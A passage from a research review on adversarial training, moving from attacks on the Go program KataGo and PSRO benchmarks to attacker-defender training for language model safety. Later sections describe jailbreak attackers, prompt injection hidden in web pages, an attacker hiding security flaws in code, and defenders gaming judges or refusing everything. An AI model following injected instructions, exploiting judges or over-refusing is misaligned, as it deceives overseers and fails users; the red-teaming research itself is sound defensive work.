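KataGo has also changed since the attacks. The project released the first of a series of larger networks in May 2024, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack because their software would have needed an update. In 2026 it released transformer networks. The Go analysis service AI Sensei reports that these make fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but doesn't mention testing them against an attacker. There appears to be no published attack on them, so nobody knows whether a newly trained attacker could still beat them with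 a ring.

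## Do simpler training methods do as well?

Leagues, PSRO and rounds of attack and repair all give a self-play agent extra opponents. Keeping plain self-play and changing only how the agent learns from it would take less computation. In 2025, Rudolph and colleagues proposed that, in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information or simultaneous moves, well-tuned ordinary policy gradient methods match or beat methods built on fictitious play, double oracle or counterfactual regret minimization. A policy gradient method has the agent play many games and gradually raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected.

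The evidence for this is fairly strong. Policy gradients did best in a large comparison on five small games, and self-play agents have since beaten top human players at two much bigger games. But none of these experiments included a league, and the methods were designed to stop cycling. Cycling is not why KataGo loses to ring attacks.

### Seek reward, stay random, change slowly

Magnetic mirror descent, which Samuel Sokota and others introduced in 2023, is a policy gradient method that damps the cycles of plain self-play. In each situation, it chooses the new policy π that maximizes

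(average of q(a) under π) − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, π_t)

Here q(a) is the estimated value of action a, and π_t is the current policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for two identical policies and grows as they become more different. The first term favors actions with high estimated value. The second pulls the policy toward a reference policy ρ, the "magnet", with strength α. If the reference policy plays every action equally often, this pull keeps the agent's play random. The third term limits how far the policy moves in one update, and a smaller η means smaller steps.

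With such a reference policy, the new probability of each action is proportional to

[π_t(a) × exp(η q(a))]^(1/(1 + αη))

A player who throws 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors has self-play q values of 0, 0.25 and −0.25 for those moves. With η = 1 and no penalty, the update gives 49% rock, 32% paper and 19% scissors. This moves the player toward the best response, paper, but raises its exploitability from 0.25 to 0.30. With the penalty at α = 0.5, the update gives 44%, 33% and 23%, and exploitability falls to 0.20 instead.

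Without the penalty, the policy circles the equal mixture and drifts outward, while the penalty pulls it back in. Close to the equal mixture, each update multiplies the distance from it by √(1 + η²/3) / (1 + αη):

| Step size η | Penalty α | Distance from the equal mixture, per update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Grows 15% |
| 1 | 0.1 | Grows 5% |
| 1 | 0.5 | Shrinks 23% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Shrinks 0.8% |

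A penalty of 0.1 is strong enough for small steps but too weak for large ones, so the penalty and the step size have to be chosen together. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a general condition for magnetic mirror descent to converge, which is that the penalty α must exceed the step size η times a constant that depends partly on the game.

The penalty also keeps agents from reaching the exact equilibrium. In the four-move game with the well, the equilibrium never plays rock, but the reference policy plays it a quarter of the time. With α = 0.1, agents that can use all four moves still play rock about 1% of the time, and a best response wins about 0.006 per game against them. A stronger penalty would leave a larger error. Developers can reduce this error by lowering α during training or by moving the reference policy.

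PPO, the algorithm that trained the attackers in the Street Fighter experiment, has the same three ingredients. It maximizes reward, adds a bonus for spreading probability over many actions, and clips large updates. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that PPO had seemed weak in earlier studies because researchers gave it too little randomness. Popular software libraries set the weight of the bonus between 0 and 0.01 by default. In Rudolph and colleagues' own runs, policy gradient methods did best on average with a weight between 0.05 and 0.2.

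The theoretical support for simpler methods is only partial. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proved that one policy gradient method gets close to the equilibrium of the penalized game at some point in training. The proof doesn't establish when that happens, and the method differs from PPO.

### Seven methods on five games

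Most earlier papers measured exact exploitability only in tiny games such as Leduc poker, which has 936 information states. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that calculates exact exploitability in under two minutes for games with millions of them.

Four of the five games are the ordinary and "abrupt" versions of Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and Dark Hex, all played on a nine-cell board. Players can't see each other's moves in either game, and in Dark Hex they try to connect opposite edges of the board. A player who tries an occupied cell chooses again in the ordinary versions but loses the turn in the abrupt versions. The fifth game is Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player.

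The researchers compared three policy gradient methods (PPO, a variant called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent) with four others:

- neural fictitious self-play
- the original PSRO
- ESCHER, which adapts counterfactual regret minimization to neural networks
- regularized Nash dynamics, or R-NaD, which moves its reference policy during training

For each method and game, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds each. They then reran the best five settings with ten new seeds each, so that lucky runs in the first stage would not inflate the results. The two stages together took 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

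The policy gradient methods did best, with roughly equal results. Neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD came close to or matched them in a few cases, but ESCHER did badly in every game. The ranking was similar when the trained agents played each other. In a separate check of the code, magnetic mirror descent reached an exploitability of about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex.

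PSRO did much worse. The table shows the exploitability that only the best tenth of its settings reached, and the median across all of them. The worst possible exploitability is 1.

| Game | Information states, millions | Value to the first player | PSRO, best tenth | PSRO, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 6.1 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
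| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Liar's Dice | 15.7 | 0.02 | – | – |

In Dark Hex, several PSRO settings found an exact equilibrium with some seeds but not with others. This is probably because the first player can force a win without randomizing, so a single good best response solves the game. The other three board games require a mixture of policies, so PSRO must collect several good ones. These games have no dice, so two deterministic policies always produce a win, a loss or a draw, and a value such as 0.67 can arise only if a player randomizes.

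Training each policy for longer made PSRO worse, probably because the budget of 10 million steps then allowed fewer policies. When the researchers raised the maximum from 8,000 to 160,000 games per policy, the best tenth of settings reached only 0.88 to 0.97.

Better best responses alone might not have been enough to make the older approach work well. Fictitious play with exact best responses still had an exploitability between 0.10 and 0.29 after 512 rounds in the three board games that require a mixed strategy. The formula given for this calculation omits the usual halving, so the true figures may be half as large. Exact versions of counterfactual regret minimization did much better, and one of them reached about 0.001 or less in each of these games, but they traverse the whole game tree.

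### The case for PSRO

Rudolph and colleagues say that they have not established their hypothesis. They tested only one method from each older family, although PSRO has dozens of variants, and four of their five games are similar. They varied most settings only within a factor of eight of the defaults. Early experiments suggested that every method would keep improving beyond 10 million steps, so longer training might change the ranking.

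Some of the gap may also have come from the learning algorithms. In this comparison, PSRO trained its best responses with deep Q-learning, an older algorithm that learns the value of each action, while the winning methods were PPO and related algorithms.

Yu and colleagues largely removed the difference in learners. They used PPO as the learner in both PSRO and neural fictitious self-play, gave every method the same networks, and matched training budgets where they could. They calculated exact exploitability in four games, including Abrupt Dark Hex and Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. PSRO and neural fictitious self-play often improved more slowly than NashPG, the researchers' own self-play method, and in some games finished behind the methods that use a penalty. NashPG also beat both on average in Battleship, no-limit Texas hold'em and a larger version of Liar's Dice. The choice of learner is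 therefore a less convincing explanation for the weaker results of PSRO and neural fictitious self-play, but Yu and colleagues also used the original PSRO.

There appears to be no published test of newer PSRO variants on the five-game benchmark. Work on PSRO still mostly uses smaller games:

- *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* uses Liar's Dice with one three-sided die per player, along with small poker games and Goofspiel.
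- *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) compares several variants on Leduc poker and Goofspiel.
- *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tests a new meta-solver with exact best responses, which avoids the problem of learning them.

Self-play researchers have been quicker to adopt the larger games. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three of the five.

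The missing comparison could matter because the newer variants might well be competitive. In 13-card Goofspiel, Global PSRO ended with about a quarter of ordinary PSRO's estimated exploitability. The same improvement in Abrupt Dark Hex would lower PSRO's exploitability from 0.75 to about 0.18, roughly the same as magnetic mirror descent's, though the gain may not carry over.

The benchmark also leaves out leagues and exploiters. The closest evidence comes from the Street Fighter experiment, where a small league did no better against attackers than independent learning. This result fits Rudolph and colleagues' view.

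### From small boards to Stratego

Stratego is a much larger test. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, which gives more than 10^33 possible arrangements, and an opponent learns what a piece is only when it fights. In 2022, DeepMind's program DeepNash learned the game with regularized Nash dynamics, which works as follows:

1. Choose a reference policy.
2. Train by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the reference, until the policy settles.
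3. Make the result the new reference policy and repeat.

In the four-move game with α = 0.1, after the first round, the policy plays rock about 1% of the time. The second round uses that policy as its reference, instead of one that plays rock 25% of the time, and reduces rock to about 0.04%. The error keeps shrinking while the penalty stays strong enough to damp the cycles. The method converges to a Nash equilibrium if every round is solved exactly, but convergence isn't guaranteed when training with neural networks.

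R-NaD's weaker results on the small benchmark may come from its learning rule. When Yu and colleagues replaced that rule with PPO, results worsened in some of the smallest games but improved substantially in larger ones.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that this record overstated its strength. Most strong players had already left the site, and the opponents didn't know they were facing a program, so they had no reason to look for its weaknesses. In demonstration games at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it won.

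Sokota and colleagues' own program, Ataraxos, also learned by self-play. Its training began with a strong penalty and large updates, then reduced both. Reducing the penalty too quickly produced fast early progress, but the policy then lost its randomness, had trouble learning further and was often easy to exploit. Reducing it too slowly left the program weak. During a game, Ataraxos also searches ahead, using a second network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces.

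In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. He knew the program would not adapt to him, had time to prepare between games, and earned extra money for each win or draw. Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. At that year's world championship, it won 38 of 40 games against visitors. It also won all four 50-game series against three top players of Barrage, a version with eight pieces per side.

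This is stronger evidence than AlphaStar's anonymous online games, because Niemeijer could return to any weakness he found. It compares well with ROA-Star's matches, in which two of three professionals came from behind to tie. But 20 games are few compared with the millions an attacker can play to search for weaknesses. Superhuman Go programs also looked safe against people until researchers trained attackers against them.

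An experiment by Sokota and colleagues shows how a program can fit its play too closely to its own habits. The search normally stays near the policy learned through self-play. When they removed this restriction, the program's rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, well below the 2,095 it had without search. They found that the unrestricted search had exploited quirks of the program's network that other opponents did not share.

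### Self-play with no past opponents

An agent for Generals.io, an online strategy game with hidden territory, comes even closer to plain self-play. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained it with PPO for seven days on four GPUs. It played only against its current version, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. In a two-month trial, the agent topped all ten weekly rankings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. It won 189 of 256 games against one of the two strongest human players and 32 of 50 against the other.

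One of those players had a series of 256 games in which to find a trick that kept working, and he evidently didn't find one. But Straka and colleagues did not train an attacker or a league for comparison, so although the results show that superhuman play in this game doesn't require a league, they don't show that self-play removes blind spots.

The researchers also had to make early training easier, because a beginner almost never captures the opponent's base at full distance. They started with the bases two to six cells apart and gradually separated them. For deployment, they averaged the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand updates. After the early part of training, the averaged network had a mean lead of 65 Elo points over the newest version, although the lead later shrank to 32. The researchers suggest that averaging keeps useful responses to opponents the agent no longer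 meets. If so, it provides some of the benefit of saving old versions while using very few extra resources, but it covers only recent versions.

### Why Go is a different problem

In Go, players take turns and see the whole board, so a perfect player never needs to randomize. Damping cycles between strategies may still make training more stable, but KataGo's main problem is that it misjudges rings of stones, which rarely appear in its ordinary games.

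Random moves would seldom produce a ring. If a ring needed 20 particular moves and the agent played each with a probability of 10%, it would complete the sequence about once in 10^20 attempts. Lanier and colleagues note that the games in Rudolph and colleagues' benchmark require little or no exploration of this kind. Lanier and colleagues' own version of Goofspiel with long walks does require it, and regularized self-play needed help from recorded positions there.

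Starting training games from chosen positions is easier to justify in Go than in poker or Stratego. In a game with hidden information, it can change what players should infer about each other's cards or pieces, so Lanier and colleagues mark those games with a flag. In Go, the best move depends only on the position and the rules about repetition. KataGo was trained from hand-written ring positions, but this did not stop new attackers.

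Go therefore also tests whether a network can apply what it has learned to unfamiliar shapes. The small benchmark tests this to some extent, because an agent that trains for 10 million steps cannot visit all 27 million information states of Abrupt Dark Hex. But low exploitability on a nine-cell board is weak evidence that a network will correctly judge a ring of stones on a 361-point Go board.

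## How much computing does exploiter training need?

Training opponents has multiplied the computing needed to train an agent by 1.3 to 81 times, depending on the method. Vinyals and colleagues trained AlphaStar's 12 learning agents for 44 days, each on 32 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks). That is about 16,900 TPU-days, not counting the ordinary processors that ran the games. Nine of the 12 agents were exploiters, so they used three quarters of the TPU time.

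| Training | Baseline | Total with opponents | Total ÷ baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, AlphaStar's league | Three main agents: 4,224 TPU-days | 16,896 TPU-days | 4.0 |
| Laser Tag, 80 opponents | Main agent: 25 million steps | 2,025 million steps | 81 |
| Simple Push, 2 opponents | Main agent: 25 million steps | 75 million steps | 3.0 |
| Street Fighter, PSRO | Independent learning: 46 million steps | 176 million steps | 3.8 |
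| Street Fighter, fictitious self-play | Independent learning: 46 million steps | 262 million steps | 5.7 |
| Street Fighter, league | Independent learning: 46 million steps | 647 million steps | 14 |
| Go, nine rounds of attack and repair | KataGo's original training: 21,681 GPU-days | 28,296 GPU-days | 1.3 |

(The Street Fighter figures are for the agents on the left of the screen.)

Czempin and Gleave trained every opponent in Laser Tag and Simple Push for as long as the main agent, so training with n opponents took n + 1 times as much computing as training the main agent alone. AlphaStar's main agents faced almost 900 saved players, yet the whole league used only four times as much computing as its main agents. Saved players need no further training, so one exploiter that keeps saving copies of itself supplies many opponents for the computing needed to train one agent.

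The ratio for Go is low mainly because KataGo's original training used so much computing. The nine rounds still added about 6,600 GPU-days, nearly 12 times what it took to train the transformer Go program from scratch.

In Street Fighter, Li and colleagues stopped independent learning when its ratings levelled off. More training would probably have achieved little, whereas the league's ratings kept rising. Czempin and Gleave similarly argue that populations give developers a use for spare computing once self-play stops improving. The league's extra training steps in Street Fighter raised its agents' ratings, but new attackers still beat them about as often.

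### Finding a weakness costs more than repairing it

In the Go experiment, Tseng and colleagues used 5,114 GPU-days for the nine attacks and 282 for the nine repairs, a ratio of 18 to 1. Each attack took between 238 and 1,195 GPU-days, and each repair between 8 and 85. The attacks took more computing mainly because the attackers trained for 14 times as many steps as the defenders.

Some of the computing went to trial and error. In the fourth round, the attacker was making almost no progress against a defender that used 64 visits per move, so the researchers sent it back to practise against an earlier version. They later suspected that they could have started it against the final defender at 4 visits per move and saved 420 GPU-days, which is more than all nine repairs used together.

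### Where PSRO's games go

A PSRO run spends its games on training best responses and on measuring how the policies do against each other, and the number of rounds affects both. If each policy trains for b games and each pairing takes K games to measure, a two-player run with R policies per player needs roughly

bR + KR² games

counting one training budget per round. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles*, used b = 10,000 and K = 1,000 for small poker games. With those settings, the costs grow as follows:

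| Policies | Training games | Games to measure payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 50 | 500,000 | 2.5 million |
| 100 | 1 million | 10 million |

Their runs had 100 policies, so measuring payoffs took ten of every eleven games. Fewer rounds produce fewer policies, and halving the number of policies to 50 cuts the total from 11 million games to 3 million. However, no general method guarantees a small number of rounds, since double oracle can need exponentially many.

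Extra players make the payoff table grow much faster. With N players and M policies each, the latest round adds M^N − (M − 1)^N policy combinations. *Simulation-Free PSRO* gives the example of four players with ten policies each. At 1,000 games per combination, filling in the new entries takes about 3.4 million games, while training a best response usually takes about 10,000. With two players and ten policies each, the new entries would take 19,000 games.

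Training and measurement take the same amount of computing when R = b/K, which is ten policies in the poker example. In a game that is hard to learn, if each best response needed 10 million games, they would not be equal until the run had 10,000 policies. Eliminating the payoff table in such a game would save very little computing, and a developer would gain more from faster training, such as the Minimax Exploiter offers.

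### Doing without the payoff table

Like anytime PSRO, which another group developed at about the same time, Efficient PSRO avoids separate payoff measurements by adjusting the opponent's mixture using the results of the training games. It also trains several best responses in parallel and, when a new policy joins, starts from the learned mixture weights instead of equal weights.

On Kuhn and Leduc poker, Zhou and colleagues report exploitability similar to that of earlier PSRO methods, with less than a tenth of the games and less than a fiftieth of the time. Dropping the payoff table accounts for the saving in games, cutting the total from 11 million to 1 million. Much of the remaining saving in time probably came from parallel training, which uses more processors at once. The method is limited to two players.

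*Simulation-Free PSRO*, from 2026, also limits how many policies it keeps. As the population grows, each old policy appears in fewer training games, so the new policy gets less practice against it and the estimate of its strength becomes less accurate. The method therefore keeps at most, say, 30 policies and removes one whenever a new one would exceed the limit. It uses a rough payoff table, built from the results of training games, to choose which one to remove.

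The method finds the equilibrium of the rough table, sets aside the policies that the equilibrium uses, and repeats this with the rest until every policy is in a group. It then removes the policy with the least weight in the last group. Removing the policy with the lowest average could be a mistake. In the four-move game with the well, rock and scissors both average −1/3 against the other three moves, but scissors is the only move that beats paper. The equilibrium uses paper, scissors and well, so the method removes rock.

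| Game | Speed compared with ordinary PSRO |
|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 2.58 times as fast |
| Goofspiel, two players | 1.81 times as fast |
| Goofspiel, three players | 6.23 times as fast |

The new method also ended with lower exploitability in both two-player games. For three-player Goofspiel, the researchers compared only ratings, because calculating exploitability would have taken too much computation.

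These savings make it harder to choose the final mixture, because the new policy keeps improving during training and the early results in the rough table are out of date by the end of the round. The window size also needs tuning. If every equilibrium of a game mixes more than 30 policies, a window of 30 will eventually drop a policy that the equilibrium requires. The researchers also changed the method between games, using a diversity bonus without a learned opponent mixture in Leduc poker and the reverse in Goofspiel. Someone with a new game would first have to find the right combination, and the running times do not include that work.

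### Sharing games between players

Ordinary PSRO trains each player's best response in a separate set of games. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) collect one set and let every player learn from it. This divides the number of training games by the number of players.

However, the shared games contain only moves that the current mixtures play. If neither player's mixture includes the well, it never appears in the recordings and neither learner can discover that it wins. In Kuhn poker, which is small enough for the recordings to cover every situation, the shared method stayed close to ordinary PSRO. In Leduc poker, it stalled at a higher exploitability.

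Bighashdel and colleagues tried three ways of adding or making up for missing experience:

- A cautious learner that copied the old mixture wherever it had little data improved on the basic method but remained well behind ordinary PSRO.
- Random moves helped most when they made up 10% of play. Above 40%, the results were worse than with no random moves at all.
- The best version let each player use the best response it was currently training for half of its play. It came close to ordinary PSRO in Leduc poker with half the training games.

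A theorem in the paper bounds the harm from such exploration. If the learners come within ε of a best response, no player can gain more than ε + 2Rδ by changing policy at the end, where R is now the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs and δ is the share of exploratory play. The best version uses δ = 0.5, which makes the bound at least R. No player could gain more than R anyway, so the theorem guarantees nothing for this version, and only the experiments support it.

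Training the players separately in every tenth round closed the remaining gap to ordinary PSRO in Leduc poker. Over 100 rounds, this takes 1.1 million training games instead of 2 million. But the method does not reduce the number of games needed to measure payoffs. If measuring each pairing also took 1,000 games, the best version would lower the total only from 12 million games to 11 million. The method would help more in games where training takes more computing than measuring payoffs, or when combined with a method that needs no payoff table.

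### Finishing sooner without using less

*Pipeline PSRO* (McAleer, 2020) reduces the waiting time by training several policies at once. The policies form a ladder, and each trains against those below it. When the lowest policy still learning finishes, the program freezes it and starts a new one at the top. By the time a policy becomes the lowest learner, it is already partly trained.

McAleer shows that two earlier attempts to speed up PSRO, the parallel version from 2017 and the rectified Nash method, can fail to converge even in small games. Pipeline PSRO keeps a convergence guarantee, and in experiments it converged faster as the number of parallel workers increased. But Bighashdel and colleagues point out that it needs substantial computing resources and does not reduce the number of best responses. It therefore suits a developer who has many processors and little time.

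### What a defence costs an attacker

For a developer, the amount of computing a defence needs matters less than how much it adds to the computing an attack needs. In Laser Tag, the 80 opponents added 2 billion steps to the defender's training and fewer than 15 million to the attacker's, so the defender needed more than 130 extra steps for each extra step the attacker needed.

Tseng and colleagues define a related measure, the least computing needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games. The attacker may not use more computing per move than its target. Experiments can establish only an upper limit, because someone may find an attack that takes less computing to train. For a 50% win rate, the amount is at most the computing needed to train a copy of the target, and it is zero for anyone who already has a copy.

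By this standard, the nine rounds of repair in Go seem a better use of compute than the Laser Tag defence, at least when the defender searches deeply. At 4,096 visits, the attacker that beat the unrepaired KataGo took 2,223 GPU-days to train, and the one that beat the final defender took 7,337. The defender's extra 6,600 GPU-days therefore raised the compute needed for the best known attack by about 5,100 GPU-days. At 512 visits there was no such gain, since the atari attacker beat the final defender after only 1,401 GPU-days.

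The 18-to-1 ratio can also favour the defender. In the Go experiment, the researchers supplied the computing for both attack and defence, but a company that runs its agent as an online service could let outsiders find the attacks and use its own computing only for repairs. Each repair would stop only the attack that prompted it, and the agent would keep losing to that attack until the repair was ready.

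If the service also limited each user to 100,000 steps of Laser Tag a day, an attack that needs 15 million steps would take 150 days, or almost 300 against the defence with 80 opponents. Czempin and Gleave think that a population defence could defeat many attackers who have few resources, but probably not a nation-state. An attacker with many accounts could also get around the limit on each user.

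Limiting access to an agent protects it only if attackers have nothing else to practise on. Researchers developed the cyclic attack against KataGo, which anyone can download, but it also works against Golaxy and FineArt, two Go programs whose code is not public. A human expert has also reproduced several of the attacks on the repaired programs by hand, so once someone has trained an exploiter to find such an attack, others can use it without training anything.

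### How many opponents a harder game needs

Nobody knows how the number of opponents needed grows with the complexity of the game. Two were enough in Simple Push, but 80 only delayed attackers in Laser Tag.

Czempin and Gleave say that if the number of opponents has to grow with the number of possible situations, the method will soon require too much computing, because each opponent also takes longer to train. They think the number more likely depends on how many broad strategies the game allows. Some games with small payoff tables are strategically complicated, while some visually complex video games have only a few sensible plans.

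The number of opponents a game requires could make a large difference to the total computing needed. Suppose two opponents are enough in one game, and a new game takes ten times as much training per agent. If two are still enough, the total computing rises tenfold. If the new game needs 20, it rises seventyfold, because there are 21 agents to train instead of three, counting the main agent.

Czempin and Gleave also ask whether fewer opponents would be enough if developers trained them to be as different as possible. ROA-Star's results are encouraging, since choosing goals for its exploiters improved the main agent's worst result with the same amount of computing. But that experiment did not vary the number of exploiters, so it does not show how many a league could remove.

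## Are exploiters useful in training language models?

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding wordings that get an answer anyway. Some developers now train a second model to find these failures, much as an exploiter does in a league. In most comparisons so far, models trained against a learning attacker resisted attacks better than those trained on a fixed collection of attacks. But few researchers have frozen the finished model and trained a new attacker against it, so nobody knows how much weakness usually remains.

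### Safety training as a game

An attacker model writes a request meant to draw out a harmful answer, a defender model replies, and a judge scores the exchange. Both models learn from the score through reinforcement learning. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that produce a harmful answer. A perfect defender could keep this rate at zero, so every genuine success reveals a weakness, even if most attacks fail.

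Go has exact rules for deciding who has won, but there are none for deciding whether an answer is harmful, so the judge is usually another language model, which can make mistakes. If it approves some kind of harmful answer, the defender isn't penalized for giving it. If it marks harmless answers as harmful, the attacker can earn reward without finding a real weakness.

The defender also has to stay helpful. If training penalized only harmful answers, the defender could win by refusing everything, so developers mix in harmless requests and penalize it for refusing them.

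Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that the game between attacker and defender should not be zero-sum, because an attacker that gains whatever the defender loses can win by confusing it into writing gibberish, which is neither safe nor useful. Their attacker instead earns reward when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful. Their judge picks the better of two answers, because language models compare answers more reliably than they score them individually.

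### One model on both sides

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a zero-sum score for the main part of the reward. In its method, Self-RedTeam, first released in 2025, a single model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it to mislead the defender, which answers the new version without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A judge model then classifies the request and the answer as harmful or harmless and records whether the defender refused.

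Their theorem is that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every possible request safely. Let r be the judge's score for an answer, from −1 to 1, where a negative score means unsafe. The defender tries to raise r and the attacker tries to lower it. The theorem assumes that a plain refusal always scores 0. A defender that refuses everything therefore averages 0, so an equilibrium defender must average at least 0. Suppose its answers to one request averaged −0.5. The attacker could then gain by sending only that request, which would lower the defender's average to −0.5, so the pair could not have been at equilibrium.

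This argument holds only if the attacker can send any request. During training, however, the attacker only rewrites the requests it receives, and it loses reward if it changes their intent. If it never discovers a certain kind of request, the defender may stay weak against it, just as players who never throw the well stay weak against the well. In the theorem, an answer also counts as safe whenever the judge rates it safe. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

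*MAGIC* (2026) trains a separate attacker and defender, and aims for a stricter equilibrium than the Nash equilibrium. It requires the defender to give the best available answer to every possible request, whereas a Nash equilibrium allows a merely acceptable answer to a request that the attacker never sends. The stricter equilibrium better describes what developers want, but defining it does not show that training will reach it.

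Liu and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows results for the largest, Qwen2.5-14B. The first three columns of figures show the attack success rate on sets of misleading harmful requests, and the last shows how often a judge preferred the model's ordinary answers to GPT-4o's.

| Training | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | Preferred to GPT-4o |
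|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2% | 13.1% | 16.9% | 36.9% |
| Defender only, fixed attacks | 51.4% | 8.3% | 9.4% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 5.4% | 21.0% |
| Defender only, plus examples of good answers | 50.5% | 8.4% | 12.2% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, plus examples of good answers | 37.2% | 6.4% | 8.0% | 38.1% |

A model trained by self-play resisted attacks better than one trained on fixed attacks, but self-play alone badly damaged its ordinary answers. Adding examples of good answers to the training repaired that damage but lost some of the safety gain. Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training the defender alone, but the two took about the same time when both included the examples.

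The judge that rewarded the models in training also scored some of the benchmarks, so the models might have learned only to score well with that judge. Liu and colleagues checked this with other judges and with benchmarks that have their own labels, and the improvement remained.

The tests also included three automated attack methods that adjust their requests to the target. After self-play, the success rates of two of these against the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 22% to 11% and from 17% to 11%. The third, which plans a conversation over several turns, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. These methods search for attacks but do not learn from one target to the next. The tests did not include an attacker trained against the finished defender.

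Paulus and colleagues object to using one model as both attacker and defender, because a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe to deploy. They train two separate models and report that their defender resists strong adaptive attacks better than earlier defended models. But separate models can become badly matched, so *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains the attacker in advance to keep the defender from dominating. AlphaStar's main exploiters faced the same problem.

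### Why a lone attacker repeats itself

Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, to see what the defender's learning contributed. By the end, 86% of this attacker's attacks used the same tactic, even when it started from very different requests, whereas no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks in self-play. It also often changed the intent of the request it was supposed to rewrite.

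An attacker has no incentive to drop a tactic that keeps working. In self-play, as in a league, the defender learns to resist that tactic, so the attacker has to look for another.

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) give an earlier example of the problem in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*. When they trained an attacker against a fixed defender, more than three quarters of its requests were about stealing or killing. To address this, they applied PSRO with a population of attackers, a population of defenders and a bonus for new policies that differ from old ones. They call the contest the Red Teaming Game.

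Each contest was a conversation with three requests and three answers. The first request came from a human-written collection, and the attacker wrote the other two. A judge model gave each answer a toxicity score, which was positive for harmful answers. After 15 rounds, measured exploitability had fallen from 6.2 to about 0.8 on this scale. These figures add both sides' gains without halving the sum.

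Ma and colleagues also trained an attacker and a defender in the ordinary way, each against one fixed opponent, and matched them with models from the PSRO run:

| Attacker | Defender | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed opponent | Trained against that opponent | −9.65 |
| From PSRO | Trained against one fixed opponent | +7.43 |
| Trained against one fixed opponent | Fixed opponent | +10.02 |
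| Trained against one fixed opponent | From PSRO | −6.90 |

The ordinary defender was safe against the attacker it had trained against but lost clearly to the PSRO attacker. The PSRO defender held off an attacker trained to beat a different defender. The comparison does not include an attacker trained against the PSRO defender itself, which would be a much harder test. The models were also small by current standards, with 3 billion parameters.

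### Four attackers and four defenders

In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested whether a population of attackers and defenders does better than a single pair with the same training budget. Each defender was a guard, a model that screens requests to another model. They trained four attackers and four guards, and every 50 rounds they replaced the weakest model on each side with a variation or combination of stronger ones. The final test used only the best guard.

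The method also has two guards face the same attack, and each learns from the difference between its score and the other's. If they score 0.9 and 0.7, their learning signals are +0.2 and −0.2. This removes the effect of an attack being unusually easy or difficult.

| Guard | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 2.1% |
| Trained on fixed examples | 9.2% | 3.5% |
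| One attacker and one guard | 8.2% | 3.7% |
| Four of each, ordinary learning signal | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Four of each, compared on the same attack | 4.6% | 3.8% |

The population accounts for most of the improvement over a single pair, and it barely increased unnecessary refusals.

Pahwa and colleagues also ran a version in which a judge model's mistakes matter much less. The attacker changes a program to complete a real task while hiding a known type of security flaw in the change. The researchers' software builds the program and tries to exploit the flaw, and the attacker earns nothing if the exploit fails. The defender has to tell flawed changes from clean ones, a task on which guessing would give 50% accuracy.

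The defenders' accuracy on four applications they had never seen was 60.8% after training against a frozen attacker and 61.4% after training against one that kept learning. With four models on each side, accuracy was 62.5% with the ordinary learning signal and 64.8% with the comparison between peers. In these tests, adding opponents helped only a little, and the better learning signal helped more.

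In both settings, the researchers froze the defender before testing it on new material. They also tested their guard against attacks developed for a different guard. Of these attacks, 27.8% succeeded against the original guard and 9.3% succeeded against theirs. An attacker trained directly against their finished guard might succeed more often.

### Agents that read untrusted text

A language model that can use a browser, email or other tools also faces prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message to make the model follow them instead of its user's. Software can often detect directly whether an attack worked, for example by checking whether the model sent data to the wrong place.

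Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, trained an attacker and a defender for this setting and saved past versions of both. In half of the training games that included an attack, one side was a past version. The defender earned 1 point for completing its task safely, lost 0.2 for staying safe but failing the task, and lost 1 if the attack worked, so it lost points if it refused to do anything.

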